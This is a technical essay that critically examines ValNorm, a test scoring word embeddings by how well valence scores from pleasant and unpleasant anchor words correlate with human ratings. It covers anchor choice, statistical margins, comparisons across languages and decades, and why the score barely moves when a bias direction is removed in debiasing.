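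The right evidence would be a count of the words that score above 0.47 or below −0.47. Even in a good embedding, many words should fall between these thresholds, because people rate many words as neutral. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) is more careful with the p-value of the ordinary WEAT. It treats the p-value as a second measure of how easily two groups of words separate, where 0.5 means no separation and 0 or 1 means perfect separation. None of this affects the ValNorm score, which Toney and Caliskan compute from the effect sizes alone.

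There are two further reasons not to rely on the p-value. First, the test treats the fifty anchors as independent evidence, but many of them belong to a few topics. "Murder", "assault", "jail", "kill" and "prison" all concern crime, and "sickness", "death", "cancer" and "agony" concern illness. A word like "judge" probably lies close to all the crime words and could come out as significantly unpleasant for that reason alone. Second, the test uses only one trained embedding, so it does not account for chance in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares embeddings trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. Their accuracy on word analogies ranged only from 76.2 to 76.7 per cent, and their gender associations were consistently strong. But on three WEAT tests about race, the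 seed often determined whether an association was significant.

### Anchor words among the target words

The fifty anchors come from the psychology of prejudice. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, who introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998, needed words that participants would sort as pleasant or unpleasant without hesitation. They chose the words from the norms of Bellezza and colleagues, who included Greenwald himself and Mahzarin Banaji, another early researcher on the test. Caliskan and colleagues reused the lists in WEAT, and ValNorm uses the lists from WEAT.

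ValNorm's best-known result takes its target words from the same norms as its anchors, so the anchors should be among the 399 words whose pleasantness the embedding must predict. The 36 words that Bellezza and colleagues print as a sample include four anchors: "cheer", "love", "ugly" and "vomit". Toney and Caliskan use the whole word column of the ratings as targets, do not mention removing the anchors, and count 399 "valence tasks" for this list. If all fifty anchors are present, they make up one eighth of the test.

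An anchor that is also a target has a cosine of 1 with itself. One would expect this to flatter the embedding, and it does raise the top of the fraction, but it raises the standard deviation as well. Suppose that "loyal" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant anchors and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, and a standard deviation of 0.10 within each set. Its score is then 0.15/0.125, or 1.20. Now replace one typical pleasant cosine with a 1:

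| | Difference of averages | Standard deviation of all fifty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word itself | 0.150 | 0.125 | 1.20 |
| With the word itself | 0.178 | 0.165 | 1.08 |

The score falls because one very high cosine adds more to the scatter than to the difference, which is also why word 3 scored lower than word 1 in the earlier example. For a pleasant anchor that the embedding places badly, the score rises instead. If its average cosine were 0.30 with both sets, its score would rise from 0 to 0.20. With these numbers, the cosine of 1 raises scores that would otherwise be below about 0.68 and lowers those above.

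The anchors are also likely to be easy targets. They are strongly pleasant or unpleasant, their vectors help to define the axis, and the set includes words close to them in meaning ("jail" and "prison", "heaven" and "paradise"). The formula for range restriction gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. A correlation of 0.88 means that the variance of the errors is about 0.29 times the variance of the ratings. If the embedding had placed all fifty anchors perfectly, the entire error would come from the other 349 words, and their ratio would be 0.29 × 399/349, or 0.33. The correlation over those words alone would then be 0.87, though it might be slightly lower because leaving out fifty extreme words narrows the range. The overlap is a design flaw that could be avoided by dropping the anchors from the targets, but it cannot be the main source of the high correlation. In the list of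 Warriner and colleagues, the anchors make up less than half a per cent of the words.

### How much depends on the choice of anchors

A different choice of anchors would give a different axis. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that replacing the anchors with words of much the same meaning can reverse a WEAT result. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the anchors were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Similar reversals occurred for "dog" and "cat", and for "bowtie" and "corsage".

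In all these cases the effect size was 2 or −2, the limits of its range, because when each group contains a single word, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two words' scores, however small that difference is. SC-WEAT has the same weakness if each anchor set contains only one word, since a single cosine can't vary around its own average.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' other objection is that differences in word frequency can make an unbiased word look biased. They define a target word as unbiased towards two anchors if it is equally associated with both in the training text, and they prove that, under ideal conditions, its vector then has the same dot product with both. A cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of the vectors, and length varies with a word's frequency. For example, suppose a target vector has length 5 and its dot product with each anchor is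 6. If the pleasant anchor has length 4 and the unpleasant one length 3, the cosines are 0.3 and 0.4, so the unbiased word appears more strongly associated with the unpleasant anchor. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that gender words tend to come in pairs of similar frequency, like "boy" and "girl", but that pleasant and unpleasant words need not.

The condition may fail for ValNorm. Bellezza and colleagues also asked students how often they used or encountered each of the 399 words, and these familiarity ratings correlated with pleasantness at 0.46. Pleasant words therefore seem to be more common. If the anchors follow this pattern, a neutral word's score will be off by an amount that depends on its dot products with them. This error differs from word to word, so it can affect the correlation with the ratings, which a constant error would not. The link between pleasantness and familiarity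 could also raise an embedding's ValNorm score. Vectors carry traces of word frequency, and a measure that picked up only frequency could still correlate somewhat with the pleasantness ratings.

Toney and Caliskan reply briefly to Ethayarajh and colleagues, arguing that their word sets mitigate the problems because each has at least eight words, as WEAT requires. This is a good answer to the first objection. With 25 anchors on each side, a score near 2 requires real agreement among them, and the oddities of one word, such as the verb "man", have little effect on the score. The reply is a weaker answer to the second objection. Averaging over more words removes accidental differences in frequency between the two sets, but if pleasant words are more common in general, a longer list will have the same imbalance.

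Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement called the relational inner product association. It takes pairs of opposed words, finds the main direction of the differences between them, and computes the dot product of that direction with the unscaled target vector. The method is hard to apply to valence. "Woman" is the obvious partner of "man", but "diploma" and "rainbow" have no unpleasant counterparts, so any pairing of the pleasant and unpleasant word lists would be arbitrary.

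The choice of words appears to matter much less for people. Greenwald and colleagues tried their test with five words per category and with 25, and found no significant difference. *The good and the bad*, a study of 13 versions of the test with more than 60,000 participants, compared 64 positive and negative words and found similar measurement quality for all of them. Even versions that showed only the category labels worked satisfactorily. These results offer less reassurance about embeddings, because participants know which category they are sorting by and can respond to the pleasantness of "diamond" alone, whereas a cosine is affected by all the word's associations, including jewellery, mining and baseball.

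Embeddings seem to need more words. *Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language* (2018) predicted the emotional ratings of words from their vectors, starting from a set of words with known ratings. It tried about 1,000 such words and then only 19, which earlier work had picked because their emotional meaning was stable over time. Every result with the 19 words was far worse. ValNorm uses 50 words, closer to 19 than to 1,000, but its method is different, so the comparison suggests that more words would help without showing how much. A simple, direct check would be to draw many random sets of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant anchors from the strongly rated words on Bellezza's list and see how much the ValNorm score changes.

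Translation changes the anchors too. Toney and Caliskan had native speakers verify the translations, but the printed lists are no longer equal in length, and some repeat words. The Chinese list has 16 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant ones, and the Spanish list has 22 pleasant words. In German, "glücklich" translates both "lucky" and "happy", so it counts twice in the average. The Turkish list uses "cennet" for both "heaven" and "paradise", and the Portuguese list prints six unpleasant words twice. With sets of unequal size, the limit of 2 no longer holds exactly (for Chinese it is about 2.05), and the permutation test for equal sets no longer applies. These defects are small, but they make the axis from unpleasant to pleasant somewhat different in each language. A lower ValNorm score in one language could therefore come from its anchors, its embedding or its ratings.

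### Earlier and supervised methods

Researchers scored words by their association with known good and bad words before word2vec existed. *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses* (Sedoc, Buechel and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work from 1997 and 2003. In the 2003 work, Peter Turney and Michael Littman measured how strongly a word was associated with a few positive seed words, which serve the same purpose as ValNorm's anchors, and subtracted its association with a few negative ones. SC-WEAT has the same structure but also divides by the standard deviation. Turney and Littman wanted to know whether words expressed praise or criticism, and they used human labels to test their method. In ValNorm, Toney and Caliskan keep the method fixed and use human ratings to test the embedding.

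Most later work on predicting valence is supervised, meaning that a program learns from words with known ratings. A simple version finds a weight for each of the 300 numbers in a vector, so that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the human ratings, and then applies the weights to new words. Researchers use such methods to extend norms without collecting more human ratings. Köper and Schulte im Walde (2016), in *Automatically Generated Affective Norms of Abstractness, Arousal, Imageability and Valence*, produced ratings for 350,000 German words.

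Supervision can also come from ratings of whole texts. Sedoc and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a document's rating from the average of its word vectors, then applied it to the vectors of single words. Its valence estimates correlated with human word ratings at 0.64. Simpler methods without embeddings, such as averaging the ratings of all documents in which a word occurs, reached 0.31 to 0.39. ValNorm's 0.88 is higher, but this doesn't show that SC-WEAT is the better predictor, because the network was trained without word ratings and the tests used different word lists.

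SC-WEAT learns no weights, so human judgment affects the score only through the choice of fifty words and their division into two sets. A supervised predictor would be a poor substitute in ValNorm. With 300 weights and 399 words, it could fit much of the variation in the ratings by chance, so it would need a larger list and a separate set of words for testing. Its result would also depend on the training procedure as well as the embedding.

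SC-WEAT and a trained predictor would also respond differently to debiasing. Suppose debiasing removes part of the axis between the pleasant and unpleasant anchors, but other directions still carry information about valence. A predictor retrained on the altered vectors could rely more on those directions and do nearly as well as before. SC-WEAT has no trained weights to adjust, so it can detect a loss along its axis that retraining would hide, but it can also miss valence information in other directions.

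## From word scores to one score for the embedding

SC-WEAT gives each rated word a valence score. ValNorm turns these scores into a single number for the whole embedding. Toney and Caliskan define the procedure in four steps:

1. Take the words on a rated list as the target words.
2. Take the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words as the anchors.
3. Compute the word valence score of every target word from the embedding.
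4. Compute Pearson's correlation between these scores and the human ratings.

The correlation is the ValNorm score.

Here is the last step for five words, using invented numbers, with ratings on a five-point scale. The average rating is 3, and the average word valence score is 0.2.

| | Human rating | Distance from average | Word valence score | Distance from average | Product of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
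| kindness | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| banquet | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| hat | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| malaria | 2 | −1 | −1.2 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| torture | 1 | −2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The products add up to 6.7. The squared distances add up to 10 for the ratings and 5.3 for the scores, so

$$r = \frac{6.7}{\sqrt{10 \times 5.3}} = 0.92$$

The embedding ranks "malaria" and "torture" in the wrong order, but both words are well below average in the human ratings and in its scores, so the correlation remains high.

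### What the correlation ignores

The formula uses only the scores' distances from their average, and dividing by the overall size of those distances removes the units. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, therefore doesn't change the correlation, which makes it easy to compare measurements on different scales. For instance, Kriegmair and Wulff could correlate models' valence ratings from −3 to 3 with human ratings from 0 to 1 without converting either.

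It also means that ValNorm cannot detect a shift of the whole vocabulary. Halving the five scores above and adding 0.7 to each gives 1.45, 1.15, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.3. All five words, including "torture", now lean toward pleasant, but the correlation is still 0.92.

A high correlation doesn't require a fine ordering either. Suppose the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and a crude method gives a score of 1 to every word above the middle and −1 to every word below it. The correlation between these scores and the ratings is the average distance of the ratings from the middle (1) divided by their standard deviation (1.15), or 0.87. On the list of Bellezza and colleagues, where most words come from the two ends of the scale, the correlation would probably be even higher. Unlike the crude method, real embeddings put some words on the wrong side and capture some of the order within each side. A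 ValNorm score of 0.88 doesn't show how much of that order they capture, but separate correlations for the pleasant and the unpleasant words would.

A linear correlation depends on the gaps between words' scores as well as their order. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the most pleasant emotion words form a separate cluster in Anthropic's Claude but blend gradually into the others in Google's Gemma. The paper attributes part of Gemma's lower correlation with human valence ratings to this difference, which leaves the order unchanged. A rank correlation avoids the problem because it uses only the order. For valence the choice may matter little in practice, since Martínez and colleagues found rank correlations only slightly below Pearson's when they compared sets of ratings and estimates. A rank correlation would not expose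 the crude method, though. Ranks are evenly spread by definition, so the method would again reach 0.87.

Missing words can raise or lower the score. An embedding has vectors only for words that were frequent enough in its training text, and testers usually drop the others. In the example, an embedding without a vector for "malaria" would score 0.99 instead of 0.92, because the test would leave out the word it gets most wrong. Without "kindness" it would score 0.86. The words missing from an embedding trained on little text are mostly rare ones, whose vectors would have been poor, so dropping them tends to inflate its score. Two scores are strictly comparable only if they come from the same words. Checks before and after debiasing normally use the same words, but comparisons between languages or decades do not.

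### Seven English embeddings

Toney and Caliskan ran ValNorm on seven pretrained English embeddings. One was trained with word2vec on Google News, and two with GloVe, one on web pages and the other on Twitter. Three came from fastText, which is similar to word2vec but also learns vectors for pieces of words. The seventh was ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines several sources. On Bellezza's 399 words, the seven scores were between 0.82 and 0.88.

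Toney and Caliskan then ran six established tests on the same embeddings. Five test word-pair similarity: WordSim (353 pairs), SimLex (999), RareWord (2,034), MEN (3,000) and SimVerb (3,500). The sixth consists of almost 20,000 analogy questions. ValNorm with Bellezza's list scored higher than all six. With the longer lists, ANEW and Warriner's, it consistently scored higher than SimLex, RareWord and SimVerb, but they do not claim the same for WordSim and MEN. They conclude that ValNorm "outperforms" traditional tests and measures valence accurately whatever the size of the task.

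Comparing the analogy result with a correlation has little meaning, because the analogy result is the share of questions answered correctly. The comparison with the similarity tests has a deeper problem, because the correlations measure how well the embeddings did, and embeddings may do better on one test than on another simply because it is easier.

Two tests of rare words make the point. RareWord relied on crowd workers, and Pilehvar, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2018), in *CARD-660*, found many strange ratings in it. "Tricolour" and "flag" received 5.80 out of 10 for similarity, while "tricolor" and "flag" received 0.71. By their rough calculation, the ratings of any two workers correlated at only about 0.40. They built a replacement with 660 pairs, for which eight trained raters checked unfamiliar words and reconsidered ratings that were far from everyone else's. Agreement between pairs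 of raters rose to 0.89. Embeddings did worse on the better test:

| | RareWord | CARD-660 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | about 0.40 | 0.89 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Much of the drop comes from words missing from the embeddings. The word2vec vectors lack at least one word in 75 per cent of the CARD-660 pairs, compared with 10 per cent in RareWord. The higher correlation on RareWord does not make it the better test.

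People may agree more about pleasantness than about similarity, which would give ValNorm a more reliable standard. In *SimLex-999* (2014), the ratings of two people correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.61 for WordSim. Raters agreed most about pairs of adjectives, possibly because many of these lie on a single scale, such as from "freezing" to "hot". Valence is also a single scale. Similarity is vaguer, and people easily confuse it with association. For example, a car and a tyre belong together but are very different things.

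Noisy ratings cannot explain most of the gap, however, because the tests average ratings across people. By the formula for the reliability of an average, 36 raters (the minimum in SimLex) who agree at 0.67 give averages with a reliability of 0.99. For RareWord's ten workers, who agree at only 0.40, the reliability is still 0.87, so a perfect embedding could reach $\sqrt{0.87}$, or 0.93. Some of the literature instead uses agreement between individuals as the ceiling. *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task* (2016) notes that models had reached this ceiling on most similarity tests, although a simple check by hand would suggest that they were still inferior to people. Both can be true because a prediction can match the average rating better than one rater matches another.

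The low similarity scores therefore mostly reflect a weakness of embeddings. According to *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022), embeddings tend to capture relatedness instead of similarity, because they learn from words that occur together, and they hardly distinguish synonyms from antonyms. SimLex was designed to expose this weakness. ValNorm largely avoids it, because subtracting one average cosine from the other cancels most of what "love" and "hatred" have in common.

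Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* that a good test of embeddings should use varied and reliable data with both rare and frequent words, cover many properties, run quickly, predict performance in practical tasks, and separate good embeddings from worse ones by more than chance. ValNorm is quick and uses reliable ratings, but it covers only one property. It does less well on the last criterion than its results suggest, since seven embeddings made with different methods and from different texts all scored within 0.06 of each other. Toney and Caliskan count the larger spread of scores on other tests as a weakness, but that spread is useful for choosing between embeddings if it reflects real differences in quality.

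If ordinary embeddings score above 0.8 regardless of method and source, a score of 0.5 suggests that something is wrong with the embedding. For checking debiasing, detecting a faulty embedding matters more than ranking good ones.

### Does the score respond to quality?

Reading a low score as a sign of damage assumes that ValNorm falls when an embedding gets worse. Toney and Caliskan tested this by training fastText embeddings on random samples of different sizes from a collection of film and television subtitles with about 89 million lines. More text should give better vectors. Going from 10 to 50 per cent of the collection raised the score on Bellezza's list by 0.03, and going from 50 to 100 per cent raised it by another 0.01. Scores on the similarity tests showed much the same pattern.

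The experiment supports the assumption and provides a rough scale for judging changes in the score. An embedding trained on 8.9 million lines scores 0.04 below one trained on ten times as much text, so even a fall of 0.04 after debiasing would match the effect of discarding nine tenths of the training text. The loss from debiasing would be of a different kind, because it would affect particular directions, whereas too little text makes all vectors less precise.

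The flat curve also weakens the case for one use that Toney and Caliskan suggest for ValNorm, determining whether a body of text is large enough for a representative study of bias. Pleasantness is among the easier things to learn from text, so valence scores could level off while the vectors for rarer words, such as many first names, still depend heavily on chance.

### The margin of error

A correlation computed from a few hundred words would have been somewhat different with other words. The usual way to estimate by how much is Fisher's transformation, which *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* sets out for comparing correlations. It converts *r* into

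$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln\left(\frac{1 + r}{1 - r}\right)$$

The distribution of *z* is close to normal, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for *n* words. Toney and Caliskan report a score of 0.87 for 381 English words, which gives a *z* of 1.333 and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{378}$, or 0.051. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 1.232 and 1.434, and converting these back gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 0.89.

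The calculation treats the words as a random sample from a larger stock of similar words and assumes that ratings and scores are roughly normally distributed. Neither is quite true of Bellezza's list. A bootstrap avoids the second assumption by drawing words from the list at random, with replacement, and recomputing the correlation, thousands of times over. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* bootstraps a valence correlation of 0.72 over 45 emotion words and gets an interval from 0.54 to 0.85. Fisher's method gives 0.54 to 0.84 for the same numbers, so it seems good enough here.

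Among the seven English embeddings, the best score is 0.88 (interval 0.86 to 0.90) and the worst is 0.82 (interval 0.79 to 0.85). The difference between these two is probably real. But adjacent scores in the ranking are on average only 0.01 apart, so a different list of words could easily change their order.

Comparing two embeddings, however, requires a test of the difference between their scores, rather than an interval or significance test for each score. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable* points out that with 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 differs significantly from zero and one of 0.179 does not, though the two are almost equal. When two embeddings are tested on the same words and ratings, a word that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so some of the chance variation cancels out in the difference. Special tests exist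 for correlations that share a variable, as these share the human ratings. The software package *cocor* offers a range of them because no single test is best in all circumstances.

How small a difference such a test can detect depends on how closely the two embeddings' word scores agree. The next table applies a test that Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin published in 1992 to ValNorm scores of 0.87 and 0.85 over 381 words:

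| Correlation between the two embeddings' word scores | p-value for 0.87 against 0.85 | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.18 | about 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | about 0.02 |
| 0.98 | 0.0001 | about 0.01 |

Two unrelated embeddings might resemble the upper rows, while an embedding before and after the removal of one direction should resemble the last row. A before-and-after check can therefore detect changes that would be lost in a comparison between different embeddings, but researchers have to run the test, or at least publish the word scores. In the related field of word similarity tests, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) describe a "consistent omission" of significance tests in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*. They also cite work showing that many improvements reported on small word lists were not statistically significant.

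### Why a standard should be stable

A list of ratings can serve as a standard for embeddings from many sources only to the extent that people share the ratings. Suppose an embedding trained on posts from an online forum gives "loyal" a low valence score. The embedding may accurately reflect its text if communities differ widely in what they think of loyalty, but it is more likely to be wrong if nearly everyone finds loyalty pleasant. Toney and Caliskan argue that people do share these ratings, across languages and over two centuries, and that valence differs from gender stereotypes in this respect.

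Comparing one embedding before and after debiasing depends less on associations being stable across communities. The text and the ratings are the same both times, so if the community that wrote the text had unusual tastes, both scores would be lower. Stability still helps in interpreting a drop in the score, because almost anyone would consider the loss of widely shared associations damage, while the debiasing may have been meant to remove disputed ones.

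### Seven languages

To compare languages, Toney and Caliskan used fastText vectors, which are available for 157 languages, and the words from Bellezza's list as they appear in each language's norms. The intervals in the last column come from Fisher's method.

| | Target words | ValNorm score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 381 | 0.87 | 0.84–0.89 |
| Chinese | 269 | 0.85 | 0.81–0.88 |
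| Portuguese | 381 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Spanish | 381 | 0.83 | 0.80–0.86 |
| German | 370 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Polish | 375 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Turkish | 379 | 0.73 | 0.68–0.77 |

All seven scores are high, which is good evidence that the method works outside English. The order of the languages is less informative. Turkish scores clearly below English but only marginally below Polish, and the scores for English, Chinese and Portuguese are indistinguishable. The Chinese test was also different, and perhaps easier, because 130 of the 399 words were missing from the Chinese norms.

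Each of these scores compares vectors in one language with ratings by speakers of the same language. The scores therefore do not show that speakers of the seven languages agree with one another, although Toney and Caliskan cite them for that purpose. If Turkish speakers loved everything that English speakers hate, and wrote accordingly, both languages could still score 0.9. The correlations between the human ratings in different languages, from 0.83 to 0.96, do show agreement, and they do not depend on embeddings. The ValNorm scores show that each language's texts reflect its speakers' ratings.

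The comparison also depends on the translated anchors. The Chinese list has 25 unpleasant words but only 16 pleasant ones. This looks like an accident, because the 16 are translations of the first 16 English words in order, ending at "diploma" and leaving out later words such as "family", "happy" and "laughter". The Spanish list stops three words short in the same way. One German entry, "das Gefängnis" ("the prison"), includes an article, so it probably has no vector. Faults like these usually make the axis from unpleasant to pleasant less accurate and lower the score, so the high scores still stand. But the lists alone could account for a difference of 0.05 between two languages.

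### Flowers, weapons and science

The contrast with stereotypes rests on three WEATs, which Toney and Caliskan ran in all seven languages. These are the test of flowers and insects, a similar one that compares musical instruments with weapons, and the one that links science with men and the arts with women. They then computed how much each effect size varies between languages:

| | Variance | Standard deviation |
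|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Gender and science | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The standard deviation of the gender effect is about twice that of each of the other two effects. This fits the paper's claim, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because seven values give only a rough estimate of a variance. In the standard F-test, the ratio of two such variances must exceed 5.8 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the ratios here are 3.5 and 5.0.

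The effect size also makes the claim easier to support, because its scale is compressed near the limit of 2. Flowers and insects are usually well separated, so their effect size is close to that limit and has little room to vary, whereas a stereotype that is strong in one language and weak in another falls in a range where the effect size can change more.

Part of the variation in the gender test has little to do with attitudes. In Polish, the grammatical gender of the science words reversed the result. The gender test's word lists also differ more between languages, because Toney and Caliskan took the gender and science words from each country's version of the Implicit Association Test on the website of Project Implicit, a research organisation. They translated the words for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons from English.

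The translations contain errors that have the opposite effect. The Chinese list of weapons translates "club" as a social club and "tank" as a jar. The Chinese and Polish lists of insects both translate "fly" as a verb. The Portuguese list has "superada", which means "surpassed", in place of "trumpet", and the Spanish list leaves "fiddle" and "flute" in English. These errors differ between languages, so they should make the two valence effects vary more, and the true variances may well be smaller than 0.13 and 0.09. The claim that valence is more widely shared than gender stereotypes is therefore plausible, and the errors in the lists are no reason to doubt it, although the sizes of the three variances deserve little weight.

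### Two centuries of English

The historical experiment is a more direct test of stability because it holds the ratings fixed. Toney and Caliskan took existing embeddings trained on English text from each decade between 1800 and 1990, and compared each decade's word scores with the ratings that American students gave Bellezza and colleagues in the 1980s. The ValNorm scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.82.

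Suppose the vectors are equally good in all decades and score 0.82 when the valence of words matches the modern ratings. A score of 0.75 for one decade would then mean that the valence of words in that decade correlates with modern valence at about 0.75/0.82, or 0.91, which is as high as the agreement between today's Chinese and English raters. If that decade's vectors are worse, for instance because less text survives, the true correlation would be even higher.

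A correlation over the whole list can stay high even when particular words change. If about 4 per cent of the words had completely reversed their valence and the rest had not changed, the score would also fall from 0.82 to about 0.75. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) uses historical embeddings for the opposite purpose, to find words whose moral associations have shifted. It checks its method against Warriner's valence ratings, on the assumption that morally repulsive ideas also feel unpleasant. The two papers do not conflict, since a few dozen words can change a great deal while most of the vocabulary does not.

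Changes in vocabulary are a more serious problem. The embedding for the first decade contains only 280 of Bellezza's words, and the one for 1990 contains 397. The 280 are presumably words that were common enough around 1800 to get a vector and were still familiar to students in the 1980s. Toney and Caliskan acknowledge that changes in the set of words may cause slight fluctuations. But the early decades could also look more stable than they were if the words that stayed common are the ones whose meaning changed least.

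The anchors may be incomplete as well. Toney and Caliskan could not run the three WEATs on the historical embeddings because the vocabularies lacked most of the words needed, and two of those tests use the same fifty pleasant and unpleasant anchors as ValNorm. The missing words may have been mainly flowers and insects, and nearly all the anchors should have been present in 1990, when only two of Bellezza's words had no vector. But in the early decades, far fewer than fifty words may define the axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and those words may differ from decade to decade. Scoring all twenty embeddings on the target words and anchors they share would show how much of the stability comes from the words' valence.

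## How removing a bias direction changes the score

ValNorm can help check whether debiasing an embedding has damaged meaning unrelated to the bias. "Sunrise" is pleasant and "vomit" unpleasant for reasons that have little to do with gender, so removing a gender signal should not change their valence. If the ValNorm score falls, the removal has probably done such damage. Bolukbasi and colleagues also wanted neutral words to keep the associations that don't depend on gender, such as those among fashion words or among football words. To judge how strongly a steady score shows that this other meaning survived, we need to look at the geometry, starting with a single cosine.

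### One cosine, before and after

Let *w* be the vector of a target word and *a* that of an anchor word, both scaled to length 1, and let *g* be a bias direction of length 1. Write $w_g$ for *w*·*g* and $a_g$ for *a*·*g*, the components of the two words along *g*. Removing the direction turns the vectors into $w - w_g g$ and $a - a_g g$. Because *g*·*g* is 1, their dot product is

$$(w - w_g g)\cdot(a - a_g g) = w\cdot a - w_g a_g - w_g a_g + w_g a_g = w\cdot a - w_g a_g$$

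The same expansion gives the squared lengths of the new vectors, $1 - w_g^2$ and $1 - a_g^2$. The new cosine is therefore

$$\cos(w', a') = \frac{w\cdot a - w_g a_g}{\sqrt{1 - w_g^2}\,\sqrt{1 - a_g^2}}$$

Here are two pairs of words that both start with a cosine of 0.40:

| Component of target word | Component of anchor | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
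| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 | 0.980 × 0.995 = 0.975 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.800 × 0.866 = 0.693 | 0.14 |

In the first pair, both words have small components along *g*, so removing it hardly changes their cosine. In the second, *g* contributes three quarters of the dot product, so removing it eliminates most of the similarity. The cosine can also rise if the two words lie on opposite sides of *g*. For example, when their components along *g* are 0.3 and −0.2, removing the direction raises their cosine from 0.40 to 0.49.

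Removing the component along $g$ from only one of the two vectors gives the same cosine numerator as removing it from both, since $w\cdot(a - a_g g)$ also equals $w\cdot a - w_g a_g$. Bolukbasi and colleagues exempt words like "father" from the subtraction, but the cosines between "father" and the altered words still change.

### From fifty cosines to the score

Removing the direction can change a word's cosines a lot without changing its valence score, because the score compares the word's fifty cosines with one another. The factor $\sqrt{1 - w_g^2}$ divides all fifty, so it drops out of the score. If all the anchors also have the same component along *g*, each cosine loses the same amount and is rescaled by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. Suppose the word in the second row of the table has a cosine of 0.40 with a pleasant anchor and 0.30 with an unpleasant one, and every anchor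 has a component of 0.5 along *g*. The two cosines fall to 0.14 and 0. The gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.14, but the spread of all fifty cosines grows by the same factor.

The score moves when the anchors differ along *g*. For small components, the anchors' own rescaling is negligible (0.995 for a component of 0.1). The difference between a word's average cosines with the pleasant and unpleasant anchors, called *D* earlier, then becomes approximately

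$$D' = D - w_g(\bar{a}_g - \bar{b}_g)$$

where $\bar{a}_g$ and $\bar{b}_g$ are the average components of the pleasant and unpleasant anchors along *g*. Call $\bar{a}_g - \bar{b}_g$ the anchor gap. If it is 0.10, a word with a component of 0.3 loses 0.03 from its *D*, and a word with a component of −0.3 gains 0.03.

A sizeable change in the ValNorm score usually requires both that *g* separates the pleasant anchors from the unpleasant ones and that the target words differ along *g*. If the anchor gap is zero, *D* doesn't change for any word, though the score can still shift a little through the standard deviation, because anchors scattered along *g* add to the spread of the cosines. If all the target words have the same component along *g*, *D* changes by the same amount for each of them, which doesn't affect the correlation.

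The second condition holds for gender. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) lists "glamorous" and "beautiful" among the adjectives furthest towards the female end of a gender direction, and "strong" and "powerful" among those furthest towards the male end. Because there are pleasant words at both ends, the anchor gap may well be small.

Where both conditions hold, the score can fall or rise. It falls if the target words' positions along *g* follow their pleasantness, because removing *g* then discards useful information. It can rise if the positions are unrelated to pleasantness, as is likely with grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, the words for life and death are both feminine, and the words for love and hatred are both masculine. If the pleasant anchors on a Spanish list included more feminine nouns than the unpleasant ones, every feminine target word would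 score as slightly more pleasant than its meaning warrants, and removing the gender direction would remove that error.

*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) found that inanimate nouns lie closer to nouns of the same grammatical gender, and that removing this effect improved the embeddings. A rise in the ValNorm score after such a removal is therefore not surprising, though it may reflect the balance of the anchor list more than the embedding.

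### Why a pass can be weak evidence

Dev and Phillips write that going from 300 dimensions to 299 "should have minimal effects" on what an embedding can express. This is a good argument for removing a single direction, but it also means that the embedding will usually pass a quality test whichever direction is removed.

A rough calculation shows how little there is to detect. Suppose that a share *f* of the variance in the word scores comes from *g*, that this part is uncorrelated with the rest, and that it contains valence and noise in the same proportion as the rest. Removing it multiplies the covariance with the human ratings by 1 − *f* and the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt{1-f}$. The ValNorm score *r* becomes

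$$r' = r\sqrt{1-f}$$

If words are spread evenly over 300 dimensions, an arbitrary direction has an average share of 1/300, and removing it should lower a score of 0.87 to 0.8685. This expected fall of 0.0015 is about half of what would be statistically significant. For 381 words, two sets of scores this similar must differ by about 0.003 in their correlation with the ratings to be significantly different by the test of Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin. A fall of 0.04, which accompanied the loss of nine tenths of the training text in Toney and Caliskan's experiment, would require a share of 9 per cent, or 27 times the average.

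In real embeddings, words vary much more along some directions than others. A gender direction built from common words like "she" and "he" is not arbitrary, so its share of the variation could be several times 1/300. Removing it would still leave the score almost unchanged. We should therefore expect an unchanged score before running the test, and we learn little from it unless the test could have come out differently.

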